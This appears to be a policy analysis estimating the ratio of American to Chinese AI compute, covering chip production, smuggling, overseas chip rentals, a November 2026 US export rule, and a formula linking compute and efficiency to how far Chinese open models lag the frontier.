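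SemiAnalysis, the most prominent optimist about Chinese manufacturing, estimated that SMIC could process 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and that 20,000 would be enough for millions of Ascend dies. Huawei is also building factories, and The Decoder's *Huawei's AI chip production boom reportedly faces a critical shortage* reports that SemiAnalysis thinks these could rival or surpass SMIC's capacity in 2026.

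This optimism applies to dies, and SemiAnalysis agrees that memory limits the number of finished chips. Together, the two views suggest that Chinese production could rise sharply once CXMT can supply enough HBM. Epoch AI expects the memory shortage to ease as Chinese production grows through 2030, but that is probably too late to change the ratio much by 2028.

### What Nvidia actually delivered in 2026

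The Council on Foreign Relations estimated that if Nvidia sold China three million H200s in 2026, China would gain more compute than it could make for itself in any year before 2028 or 2029. Actual deliveries were a few per cent of that number. Nvidia had sold almost nothing by July, and Huang said at one point that its share of the Chinese market had "dropped to zero".

Nvidia made $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China in the quarter to October 25. If all of that was for H200s at around $30,000 each, Nvidia sold about 80,000, equivalent to some 32,000 B300s. That is 5% of the 650,000 B300-equivalents that Pilz and Khan's average implies for the top five Chinese developers together. Nvidia then stopped shipping in November.

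The 600,000 chips reportedly waiting in Hong Kong would make a much bigger difference. If they exist in that number and are all H200s, they are worth about 240,000 B300-equivalents. If Pilz and Khan did not count them and Beijing let the top five developers have them all, the ratio would fall from about 10 to below 8. By releasing the chips, Beijing could then give Chinese developers more computing power in a month than Huawei can in several months.

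### The ratio to 2028

The ratio of American to Chinese chips in use changes only as fast as companies add new ones. A ratio of ten rises if American companies add more than ten chips for every one that Chinese companies add. IFP estimated in 2025 that the United States would gain 31 times as much compute as China in 2026 without exports or smuggling, but less than four times as much if China could buy the B30A, a cut-down Blackwell chip. The Trump administration declined to allow those sales.

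Suppose American developers start with 100 units of compute and Chinese developers with 10. Over a year the Americans double their compute, and the Chinese gain one unit for every 25 that the Americans add. The Americans then have 200 units and the Chinese 14, so the ratio between them rises from 10 to about 14. To keep it at 10, Chinese developers would have to get another 6 units through imports, smuggling or rented data centres abroad. Domestic production has never been large enough to hold the ratio steady, so these other channels must have supplied much of the compute that Chinese developers added.

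Rhodium Group's scenarios depend on the same channels. If Washington strictly enforces its rules on smuggling and remote access and withdraws the H200 licences, the firm expects the ratio to double from 6 to 12 in 2027. By 2030 it would reach 17 if Chinese chip production grows slowly, but fall to 5 if production grows quickly. If Trump instead strikes a deal that lets Chinese companies rent chips from American cloud providers, the ratio would peak at 7 in 2027 and fall to 5 or 3 by 2030. Rhodium thinks a muddle between the two is most likely.

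China's older chips will also become less useful. IFP found that developers have used a generation of chips for roughly four years to train leading models. Chinese companies bought their A800s and H800s before October 2023, so most of these will be more than four years old by the end of 2027. American developers have old chips too, but they are replacing them much faster.

The ratio will probably rise in 2027, and could plausibly reach the low teens if the November rule works. The forecast for 2028 is much less certain, because by then CXMT may be making HBM in volume and US policy may have changed again.

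American developers could also slow down, most obviously for lack of electricity. ARI's *The Weakest Link* argues that power increasingly determines how fast countries can build AI data centres, and that China may be better placed to supply it. By Everlyn and colleagues' count, the United States will have 56 gigawatts of data-centre capacity at the end of 2026 and China has more than 24, a ratio of only about 2.3. The ratio for compute is around ten, which suggests that China has room for many more chips than it can get, although much of the data-centre capacity in both countries runs ordinary computing. Local opposition is another obstacle in the United States, where Rhodium reports a growing backlash against new data centres.

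American companies also plan to spend far more. Four of them plan to spend $650 billion in 2026, while Alibaba plans to spend a little over $53 billion on AI over three years, according to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*. Spending on the American scale depends on investors continuing to believe it will pay off, but a moderate cut would not reverse the trend. In the example above, if American developers added 50 units rather than 100 and the Chinese still gained 4, the ratio would still rise to just under 11. It would fall only if the Americans added fewer than 40.

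Parrack discusses proposals for a deliberate slowdown, which would cap the compute that American laboratories spend on research but let them keep using AI for everything else. The cap would not change the number of chips or the ratio of about ten, but it could bring the compute going into new American models much closer to what Chinese developers use.

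## Smuggled chips, rented chips and the rule of November 2026

Chinese companies get many restricted American chips without a licensed purchase. Smugglers bring some into China, which breaks US export rules. Chinese companies rent others in data centres abroad, which was generally legal until November 2026. Renting now appears to be the larger source. Pilz and Khan project that Chinese companies will be using about 670,000 B300-equivalents outside China at the end of 2026, a third of all their compute. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a central estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled through 2025, which is about 260,000 B300-equivalents.

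### How analysts estimate smuggling

CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) estimated that about 140,000 AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. The researchers simulated the trade many times, varying the number of front companies and the size of their orders, and based those values on press reports where they could. In the median estimate, smuggled chips made up 10% of the training compute China acquired that year, but the share could have been anywhere from 1% to 40%.

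Epoch's researchers estimated the number of smuggled chips in two ways. First, they added up the chips allegedly diverted from the legal supply chain, according to indictments and news reports, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. They discounted this total for possibly false allegations and scaled it up for undetected smuggling, which gave a median of 530,000. Second, they multiplied the number of dealers in China's grey market by the volume each might handle, which gave 700,000. They combined the two results to get the central estimate, which has a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

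Much of that uncertainty is about what share of smuggling is ever discovered. Epoch assumes 10% to 80%, with a central guess of 25% that draws on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud.

ChinaTalk's estimate through 2025, 452,000 H100-equivalents, is fairly close to Epoch AI's, but the two are not fully independent, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure for 2024 and Epoch modelled the dealers much as CNAS had. Trade statistics are a more independent check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch considers this mismatch consistent with smuggling, though trade records also disagree for innocent reasons, for instance when goods pass through a third country. At the prices in the largest American prosecution, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents.

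Estimates for 2026 are rougher. Nanos and colleagues estimate that China has more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips, which would be about 750,000 chips if each needs two kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling. Epoch's median estimate was 466,000 chips at the end of 2025. Smuggling may have continued at a high rate in 2026, but the difference between the two estimates can't establish that because their methods are too different.

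### Prosecutions and the Megaspeed affair

Two cases account for about nine-tenths of the chips in Epoch's list of allegations.

| Case | H100-equivalents in Epoch's list | Legal position |
|---|---|---|
| Employees of Supermicro, an American server maker | 141,000 | US indictment |
| Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company | 111,000 | US criminal investigation |
| Hao Global | 1,776 | Plea deal |
| ALX Solutions | 1,600 | Two people charged in Los Angeles, August 2025 |

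In the Supermicro case, prosecutors accuse several employees of sending $2.5 billion of servers to a company that passed them on. They explicitly claim in the indictment that $510 million worth reached China, although other passages suggest they believe at least half of the total did. The Hao Global plea deal is firmer evidence, but it covers less than 1% of the chips in the list. Outside the United States, Singapore arrested three people in early 2025 over servers worth $390 million, according to CNAS.

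Megaspeed rents computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in Southeast Asia. That business was not in itself illegal, but some of its chips are suspected of having gone on to China. By November 2025 the company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, according to reporting that Epoch AI cites, but Nvidia counted the equivalent of only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The difference of 50,000 chips is the source of Epoch's figure of 111,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch's model allows for the possibility that none of them reached China.

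The US government has confirmed the investigation but has not published a finding that Megaspeed diverted chips. According to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), the Commerce and Justice departments said that Commerce began investigating in 2024 and that Nvidia put Megaspeed on a "no sell" list in June 2025. The Justice Department now leads a criminal investigation. Singapore has confirmed that it investigated possible false declarations about servers sent through its territory to Malaysia. On November 23, 2026, Commerce put Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian entities on the Entity List, which restricts their access to American goods, according to Rhodium Group.

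The affair became a political scandal in November, when Jensen Huang resigned from Nvidia after admitting an affair with a former Megaspeed executive. The New York Times reported that US authorities had concluded she was a Chinese intelligence asset. Huang told Congress that he did not believe this and had never given her sensitive information, according to *The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls* (2026). Nvidia's board reinstated him after 11 days. Whether the chip shipments had any connection with the alleged spying remains publicly unresolved.

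### How much Chinese companies rent

Chinese companies have rented many chips. The House Select Committee on the CCP, which wants tighter controls, cites reports that ByteDance was using about 36,000 Nvidia B200s in Malaysia through Aolani Cloud. The build-out was worth more than $2.5 billion, about 25 times the value of all the hardware Aolani had owned before. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes a $1.2 billion deal giving Tencent access to 15,000 B200s through a Japanese provider, and says Chinese customers often reserve capacity for five to seven years. The British company Nscale has leases worth about $3 billion with ByteDance, Tencent and other Chinese firms, according to a Financial Times report summarised in AIAIAI.FYI's *Nscale has about $3B in compute leasing deals with Chinese firms* (2026).

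Many of these chips train models, including Alibaba's and ByteDance's flagships. TechSpot, also citing the Financial Times, reports that this training moved abroad steadily after Washington tightened the controls in April 2025. The House committee found that companies used domestic chips in China mostly for less demanding inference.

Nobody outside the cloud companies knows how much compute China rents. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, a post from May 2026, put Chinese use between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents, based on how much of the large American cloud providers' roughly 16 million American laboratories leave for others. Pilz and Khan's projection equals about 1.7 million, towards the low end of that range. The South China Morning Post put the figure at 1 million in 2026 and expected 2.8 million by the end of 2027, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит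 санкции США через облака* (2026).

### What the rule requires

In August 2026 a US agency was already studying how Chinese companies rented Nvidia chips abroad. Stanciuc (2026), in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*, links the review to the success of Moonshot's Kimi K3. Downing (2026), in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, reports that by early November Nvidia was also restricting rentals and had set its partners a quota of 51% non-Chinese use. Chinese companies responded by trying to reserve capacity before the rules changed. Bot Mutiny's *Chinese AI Firms Are Rushing to Rent Nvidia Chips Abroad, Reuters Reports* (2026) notes that this account rests on three unnamed people.

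The new rule came into force on November 19. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies that have their headquarters or a parent company in China. The rule also covers several other countries under US arms embargoes. "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP).

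A chip's TPP is its speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 performs about 1,980 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. A B300 reaches about 60,000 because it is especially fast with 4-bit numbers. The threshold is therefore about 760 H100s or 200 B300s.

That is enough for experiments but small for training a leading model. At 40% of their top speed on 8-bit numbers, 200 B300s would need about ten months to perform the 10^25 operations Cunningham estimated for DeepSeek V4 Pro. The rule also counts linked data centres together and applies when a data centre takes on Chinese customers after receiving its chips, according to Morrison Foerster.

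Under a separate requirement, suppliers need a licence to send chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the US government considers diversion likely. This applies whoever the customer is, but companies with headquarters in the United States are exempt if they file monthly reports. The limit on serving Chinese companies does not apply to the recommendation systems that shops and social networks use (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*).

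Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a licence. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions". The public can comment until January 19, so the government may still change the details.

### The compute ratio without rented chips

If Chinese companies lost every chip they rent abroad, their compute would fall by a third, from about 2 million B300-equivalents to about 1.34 million. American companies use about 16 million, 8.1 times the current Chinese total. The ratio of American to Chinese compute, counted by who uses the chips, would therefore rise from about 8 to about 12, or to 9.7 if Chinese companies lost only half of their rented chips.

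Rhodium Group's forecast of 12 for 2027 does not confirm this result, because it starts from a lower ratio and also assumes other measures.

The actual loss may be well below a third. BIS can license existing services, and customers with five- to seven-year contracts have good reason to request licenses. Some rented chips will fall below the threshold or run recommendation systems. Beijing could also replace part of the loss by admitting the H200s reportedly waiting in Hong Kong. If there are 600,000 of them, they would replace more than a third of the rented compute.

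But the rule could matter even if no existing service closes. The South China Morning Post's projection implies that Chinese companies would have added 1.8 million H100-equivalents of rented compute in 2027, or about 720,000 B300-equivalents. That is more than Pilz and Khan think these companies rent now. New capacity requires new chips, and Washington can refuse a shipment more easily than it can stop a company from using chips already running in Malaysia.

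ByteDance is the largest renter and so has the most to lose, but its losses may not hold back open models much. It keeps its flagship Doubao models closed. It has published the weights of its smaller Seed-OSS models, but it pre-trained those on Chinese chips. The open models closest to the frontier have come from other companies, such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai.

The rule may delay the next flagship models from Moonshot and Z.ai, so a smaller loss of chips at these companies could lengthen open models' lag more than a larger loss elsewhere. Alibaba matters too, because it has trained Qwen models abroad and published many of them. ByteDance could still affect these companies indirectly, because if it lost its foreign chips, it would compete with them for the limited supply of Chinese ones.

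The rule does much less to stop people outside China from using open models that already exist, because it depends on where the customer is headquartered. *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* (Bresnick, 2026) argues that American infrastructure helps Chinese models spread.

### Objections and doubts about enforcement

Some critics consider the rule too weak. *The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls* argues that the rule controls the supply of hardware but not the renting itself, and that it depends on what exporters know about a data centre's customers. The Remote Access Security Act would let Commerce require licences for remote access directly. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, but the Senate has not. The same commentary also calls for Congress to make cloud companies verify their customers.

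Egan and Heim argued in a commentary for CNAS that renting chips is better for the United States than selling them. A rented chip stays outside China, where its owner can cut off the customer, so a complete ban on renting would give up some American leverage. Rhodium's scenario of a deal between Washington and Beijing follows similar reasoning.

The legality of past rentals is also disputed. Morrison Foerster calls some of the government's statements about the legality of earlier data-centre deployments "significant but contestable". In April 2026 the House committee, a critic of Chinese AI companies, wrote that restrictions on reaching the chips through the cloud were "non-existent". In May the Carnegie Endowment described such rentals as neither secret nor illicit. If the government tries to punish companies for old rentals, they could cite both the committee and Carnegie.

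BIS must enforce a rule that it did not write. BIS (2026) announced that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan that this had no precedent in their experience. The Treasury and the Commerce Department, which includes BIS, had already quarrelled over Megaspeed, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Commerce had been late to restrict Nvidia's exports to the company. Rhodium Group also mentions reports that Commerce paused its investigation after Nvidia's general counsel contacted BIS.

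BIS has few resources for enforcement. In 2025 CNAS estimated that smugglers in just three reported cases had probably made profits of more than twice the bureau's annual enforcement budget. Under the new rule, BIS must also police data centres in many countries. But Washington can put pressure on governments as well as companies, and Commerce has threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and further licence requirements.

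An early test of the rule may come in Indonesia, where Tencent is due to use 6,000 Nvidia GB300 chips through Nscale, according to AIAIAI.FYI. That is about 30 times the threshold, and Nscale does not qualify for the exemption for American companies, so the arrangement should need a licence unless Tencent uses the chips only for recommendations.

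## How a compute shortage becomes months of lag, and what efficiency changes

If American developers have ten times as much training compute as Chinese developers and both use it equally well, a simple calculation puts the Chinese developers about 11 months behind. In early 2026, Epoch AI found that open models lagged by only four months on average. Chinese developers may be getting more out of each chip, partly by copying, or the difference in training compute may be less than tenfold.

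### From a ratio to a lag

Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. A developer can double it by using twice as many chips, or by finding a method that reaches the same capability with half the computation. The illustrative model below assumes that two AI models trained with equal effective compute are equally capable.

Suppose the leader's effective compute grows by a factor of G each year. The leader has R times as much training compute as the follower, but the follower gets e times as much out of each unit (e is only a label here, not the mathematical constant). The follower's effective compute is then e/R of the leader's. In L years the leader's effective compute grows by a factor of G^L, so the leader was at the follower's present level L years ago if G^L = R/e. Solving for L gives:

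L = ln(R/e) / ln(G)

A G of 12 is a reasonable starting point. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that the compute behind notable models grew about fourfold a year and that efficiency grew almost threefold, which multiply to about 12. With R = 10 and e = 1, L is 0.93 years, or about 11 months. With R still at 10, a lag of four months requires R/e to be about 2.3, so e would have to be about 4.4.

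The result for DeepSeek's R1 is similar. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) puts R1's training compute at 4 × 10^24 operations and gives a speculative guess of ten times as much for OpenAI's o1. R1 came out a little more than four months after o1, so e is again about four.

### What would widen the lag

The lag stays the same as long as R, e and G do. American companies could add ten chips for every Chinese one, year after year, without extending their lead in months. If G is steady, the lag grows only if the compute ratio rises or Chinese developers lose some of their efficiency advantage.

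Even large changes in R have modest effects on the lag. With G = 12, every doubling of R adds about 3.3 months, whether R goes from 5 to 10 or from 50 to 100. If Chinese companies lost all the chips they rent abroad, the national ratio would rise from about 8 to about 12. If R rose by the same proportion, the lag would grow by about two months. A slower divergence would be hard to see. If the leaders' training compute grew fivefold a year, the followers' grew fourfold, and efficiency tripled for both, the lag would lengthen by about one month a year.

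Halving e has the same effect as doubling R, so a crackdown on distillation that halved the followers' efficiency advantage would add as many months to the lag as halving their compute.

Anthropic forecasts an American lead of 12 to 24 months. At G = 12, the formula requires R/e to be 12 for a one-year lag and 144 for a two-year lag. If e stayed at 4.4, the compute ratio R would have to exceed 50 even for the one-year lag. A compute ratio of 12 would be enough only if Chinese developers lost all of their efficiency advantage. A two-year lead would need something more, such as American laboratories using their best models to discover methods that nobody else could work out.

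### The same calculation with newer growth estimates

More recent estimates of G are higher. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, reports that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Efficiency is much harder to measure. The best guess in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* is that the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of twofold to 50-fold.

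| Yearly growth in compute and efficiency | G | Lag in months if R = 10 and e = 1 | e needed for a four-month lag | Months added if R doubles | Months added if R rises from 8 to 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute 5×, efficiency unchanged | 5 | 17.2 | 5.8 | 5.2 | 3.0 |
| Compute 4×, efficiency 3× | 12 | 11.1 | 4.4 | 3.3 | 2.0 |
| Compute 5×, efficiency 3× | 15 | 10.2 | 4.1 | 3.1 | 1.8 |
| Compute 5×, efficiency 10× | 50 | 7.1 | 2.7 | 2.1 | 1.2 |

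Faster progress shortens the lag in months because the leader passed the follower's present level more recently, but it doesn't narrow the gap in capability. If progress at the frontier slowed, the lag would lengthen even if the compute ratio stayed the same.

Compute growth could plausibly slow. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing only 2.5-fold a year. The leading laboratories' compute has grown faster than that because they have taken a larger share of the world's chips, but Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* notes that within a few years their growth may depend more directly on total production. The length of frontier training runs has also grown about 1.4-fold a year, but Epoch AI expects it to reach an economic limit of about nine months around 2027. If compute growth fell from fivefold to 2.5-fold a year and efficiency still tripled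 each year, a four-month lag would grow to 5.4 months.

### Where the formula fails

Nobody has measured e directly. It is inferred from the values chosen for R and G, so any error in them produces an error in e. The ratio of ten compares all the compute at each country's top five developers, including chips that serve customers. Luong's comparison of the largest single training runs gave a ratio of 33, which requires e to be about 14 for a four-month lag. Parrack's ratio of 3.5, for one leading laboratory and a Chinese counterpart, requires e to be only about 1.5. On this evidence, Chinese developers could be far more efficient than American ones or hardly more efficient at all.

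Liang Wenfeng estimated in 2024 that Chinese developers needed four times as much compute for the same result, which corresponds to an e of 0.25. At a ratio of ten and G = 12, this implies a lag of 18 months. That is longer than the lag of about a year that Epoch AI found at the time, and far longer than the lags measured in 2026.

The formula also assumes smooth growth, but Cloutier and colleagues describe a cycle in which a leading laboratory jumps ahead with a new kind of model and the others then close the gap. At best, the formula gives the average lag over such cycles, so the same R and e could fit a lag of two months just before a jump and six months just after it.

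Finally, the formula measures how long ago the leader reached the follower's current level. scaling01 distinguishes this from how long the follower will take to reach the leader's current level. The two times are equal if both sides grow at the same rate, but the second is longer if the follower is growing more slowly. Predicting when rivals will match a model that is new today requires the second.

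### Learning what already works

A follower saves compute because the leader has already tried many ideas and shown which ones succeed. Sometimes it helps just to know that something is possible. After OpenAI released o1, several laboratories built their own reasoning models within months, some with several times less training compute. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release, although little about it was public. Followers also learn details from published papers and from researchers who change jobs. Epoch AI thinks distillation helps followers more than any of this, possibly reducing the compute they need several-fold.

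These savings can be large because laboratories use most of their compute for experiments, not final training runs. But copying has not eliminated experiments. MiniMax and Zhipu AI still use much more compute for them than for final runs. Even a follower who understood a new method on the day of its release would need perhaps three months to train a model with it, and the leader would keep improving in the meantime.

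### DeepSeek's methods

DeepSeek has published its methods in unusual detail, so outsiders can see what each one saves. In an ordinary, "dense" model, every parameter helps process every token. A mixture-of-experts model splits much of the network into many small parts, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. DeepSeek's V3, from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token. Zhao, Deng and colleagues at DeepSeek calculated in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) that training the model took about 250 billion operations per token, compared with 2,448 billion for Meta's dense Llama 3.1 405B.

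That tenfold difference overstates the benefit of mixture of experts, because a well-designed dense model could match V3 with far fewer parameters than Llama had. Alibaba's dense Qwen 72B took only 394 billion operations per token, though it was weaker. Drawing on other studies, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that mixture of experts cuts the compute needed for a given level of performance by about half.

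DeepSeek also compresses the data used for attention, the mechanism that relates each new token to the earlier ones. A model keeps numerical summaries of earlier tokens in the KV cache so that it doesn't have to recompute them. The cache grows with the length of the text, and the time the chip takes to read it often limits how fast the model runs. V3 compresses the summaries to 70 kilobytes per token, compared with 516 for Llama 3.1 405B. For a text of 100,000 tokens, V3 needs 7 gigabytes, compared with 52 for Llama.

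V4 also merges the entries of neighbouring tokens. Some of its layers merge small groups of tokens and, for each new token, use only the merged entries that seem most relevant. Other layers merge much larger groups and use all the merged entries. The most recent tokens stay uncompressed because they tend to matter most. At a million tokens, the cache is about 2% of the size it would be in a common older design, according to *DeepSeek-V4*. DeepSeek introduced a further version of this compression in September (*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, 2026).

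A third saving comes from using less precise numbers. Storing weights in 8 bits rather than 16 halves the memory they need, and Nvidia's Hopper chips do arithmetic on 8-bit numbers about twice as fast. V4 stores its experts' weights in only 4 bits. For now this mainly saves memory, because existing chips run V4's mixture of 4-bit and 8-bit arithmetic no faster than 8-bit arithmetic alone. DeepSeek thinks future chips could run this mixture a third more efficiently.

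DeepSeek's engineers also had to deal with the H800's slow connections between chips. A mixture-of-experts model makes this problem worse because its experts are on different chips and tokens have to move between them. V4's software handles the experts in small batches, so the chips can work on one batch while the data for the next is being transferred. DeepSeek tested this on both Nvidia and Huawei chips and measured speed-ups of 1.5 to 1.73 times for ordinary inference, and up to 1.96 times for tasks that need quick responses, such as generating attempts in reinforcement learning.

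It would be wrong to multiply all these savings together. When Gundlach and colleagues combined several older improvements in one model, the total gain was 7.9-fold, not the 21.7-fold predicted by multiplying the separate gains. DeepSeek's savings also apply to different kinds of computation. Compressed attention mostly makes inference on long texts more efficient and helps pre-training much less.

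### What the $5.6 million for V3 paid for

The best-known evidence of DeepSeek's efficiency is the $5.6 million it reported as the cost of training V3. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) calculates this figure by multiplying 2.788 million hours of H800 time by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. Pre-training the model took 2.664 million of those hours, training it to handle longer texts took 119,000, and post-training took 5,000. On DeepSeek's cluster of 2,048 chips, the whole run would have taken about 57 days.

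The $5.6 million figure for DeepSeek's V3 covers only the official training run. DeepSeek said the figure excludes earlier research and experiments on model designs, methods and data. It also excludes salaries and the full price of the cluster, since DeepSeek counted only an assumed rent. A competitor developing V3 from scratch would have needed far more money.

Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million GPU hours to train on H100s, 11 times as many as DeepSeek V3, and performed no better, according to *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025). Both models were trained on about 15 trillion tokens, so nearly all of the difference comes from the number of parameters each model used per token. V3 therefore took much less compute to train than the best American open model of its time, but OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish the figures needed to compare it with their models. Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and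 the actual cost of training frontier AI models* estimated that three to five other laboratories had carried out similar optimisations well. If the American leaders were among them, as seems likely, these methods helped DeepSeek keep up but did not give it an advantage.

In September 2026 three US security agencies claimed that distillation from American models had allowed DeepSeek to understate V3's cost. China's foreign ministry called the accusations groundless. The count of chip hours could be accurate even if the agencies are right, because it would not include the hours spent training the American models that DeepSeek learned from.

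### Leaders can use the same methods

Like Chan and Huang, an analyst quoted in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) thinks scarcity has made Chinese developers more efficient, and credits it for their less compute-intensive attention methods. A founder whose company tracks how businesses use AI said in the same article that Chinese models handled about 75% of engineering tasks reasonably well at a fifth of the cost of American ones.

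American companies can also adopt these more efficient methods. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes two effects of an improvement in efficiency. The "access effect" is that more developers can afford to reach a given level of performance. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and only $5 in 2021. The "performance effect" is that every developer gets better results from the same budget, so those with the largest budgets advance the frontier while smaller developers catch up to where it used to be.

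A method that doubles everyone's efficiency changes neither R nor e in the lag formula, so the lag stays the same. If DeepSeek discovered such a method and kept it secret, e would double and DeepSeek's lag would shrink by about three months at G = 12. But DeepSeek publishes its methods, so any such advantage lasts only until its rivals have trained a model with them. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs*, written soon after R1 was released, predicted that foreign developers would use DeepSeek's techniques to build larger models rather than to save compute.

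American companies can read DeepSeek's papers but publish less about their own methods, so DeepSeek often has to work out what they did. Epoch AI also doubts that laboratories with little compute will out-invent the others. OpenAI and Google produced most of the major innovations, including modern Transformer-based language models and reasoning models, and junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for living costs. On the other hand, scarcity gives Chinese researchers a reason to try risky, unusual ideas, and a failed attempt wastes less compute when the training run is small. Overall, Epoch AI thinks efficiency probably can't make up for a tenfold shortage of compute.

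Pilz and colleagues allow for an exception when performance on a task has a ceiling, because the leader eventually has nothing left to gain and the followers catch up completely. Programs that read handwritten digits have been more than 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so a larger budget no longer buys a noticeably better one. The same may be happening with routine engineering work. A business that needs only such work could find a Chinese model good enough, even if the lag on the hardest tasks had not shrunk.

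### Gains that appear only at large scale

Some methods help developers who have a lot of compute more than those who have little. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives a made-up example of a method that doubles efficiency in a training run of 10^15 operations but multiplies it by 1,000 in a run of 10^25.

Gundlach and colleagues looked for real examples among the innovations of 2012 to 2023, a period in which earlier research had estimated that language models became 22,000 times as efficient. They trained small models with and without several well-known improvements, such as better optimisers and activation functions, and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same accuracy. Most improvements cut compute by less than half, and together they produced far less than a 22,000-fold gain.

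The team then compared Transformers, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM design at several sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extending these trends to the training runs of 2023, the team estimated that switching to Transformers had made training 352 times as efficient. A better balance between model size and amount of data, which also matters more in large runs, added a further factor of 3.7. Together, the two changes account for 88% of the total gain the team could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale.

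If this is right, much of the apparently steady progress in methods comes from using a few good methods with more and more compute. That would lengthen the lag for followers. In the extreme case where all the progress came from scale, a Chinese laboratory would already have the same methods as an American one, and no better methods would appear over time to make up for its missing chips. The lag would then depend only on the growth of physical compute, as in the top row of the table above. With a ratio of ten and no other advantage, it would be 17 months, compared with 10 if efficiency tripled every year regardless of scale.

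Researchers who are short of chips may also fail to recognise the best ideas. A method that works well only at large scale can look unremarkable in a small experiment, so a laboratory without the chips for a larger test might discard it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme form of dependence on compute, in which better algorithms improve a model only up to a limit set by its training compute. A follower at that limit could not make up for missing chips with better algorithms, and the lag formula would not apply, because it assumes that compute and efficiency multiply.

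The evidence for scale-dependence is only suggestive. The team's largest model had 29 million parameters, less than a thousandth of the number V3 uses for each token. Epoch AI points out that the estimates for 2023 extend the trends across about five orders of magnitude. The study also ends in 2023 and leaves out reinforcement learning.

Better data may explain much of the progress instead. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* describes an experiment that compared improvements in model design and training text between 2019 and 2025, and found that the text mattered more. That would make a chip shortage less harmful, because Chinese developers can use public datasets as easily as anyone else. But they don't have access to the data that American companies create or buy for themselves. Liang told his investors that DeepSeek's main weakness in post-training was a lack of high-quality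 labelled data.

### How fast catching up gets cheaper

The most relevant measure of efficiency for a follower may be how quickly the compute needed to match an existing model falls. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), estimates this from models released between 2023 and 2025. MIRI campaigns for a halt to the development of more advanced AI. The paper tracks how the least training compute used to reach each of a series of scores on the Artificial Analysis index fell over time. The median rate of decline was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average was about 60-fold.

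The results for individual scores ranged from about twofold a year to about 30,000-fold. In the discussion of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a critic objected that Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3 had distorted the results, because both used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods. Removing them reduced the weighted average to 44-fold and left the median at 16-fold. The critic still thought the method unreliable, but predicted that the compute needed to match DeepSeek's V3.2-Exp would fall about 13-fold in a year. The MIRI researcher forecast a 20-fold fall, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

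These rates can replace both e and the efficiency part of G. Suppose the compute needed to match a leader's capability falls 20-fold a year after the leader reaches it. A follower that starts with a tenth of the leader's compute and increases it fivefold a year gains on the target by a factor of 100 a year, so it covers the tenfold shortfall in six months. If the compute needed fell 16-fold a year, catching up would take 6.3 months, and at 60-fold it would take 4.8. These results are close to the lags that evaluators have measured, so falling compute requirements could explain why a tenfold shortage has set open models back only a few months.

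The agreement is partly circular, however, because MIRI's data include some of the Chinese open models whose short lag needs explaining. The rates also include gains from distillation and from tuning models to public benchmarks. The cost of running models is falling more slowly than these rates suggest. *The Price of Progress* (2025) divides the fall in the price of using open models by the fall in hardware prices, which leaves an improvement of about threefold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* accepts that figure but attributes most of it to distillation.

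If distillation is that important, new limits on it could lengthen the lag more than the loss of chips would. At a catch-up rate of 20-fold a year, a rise in the compute ratio from 10 to 14 would lengthen the six-month lag to just under seven months, provided the follower's compute still grew fivefold a year. If limits on distillation also cut the catch-up rate to tenfold a year, the lag would be about eight months.

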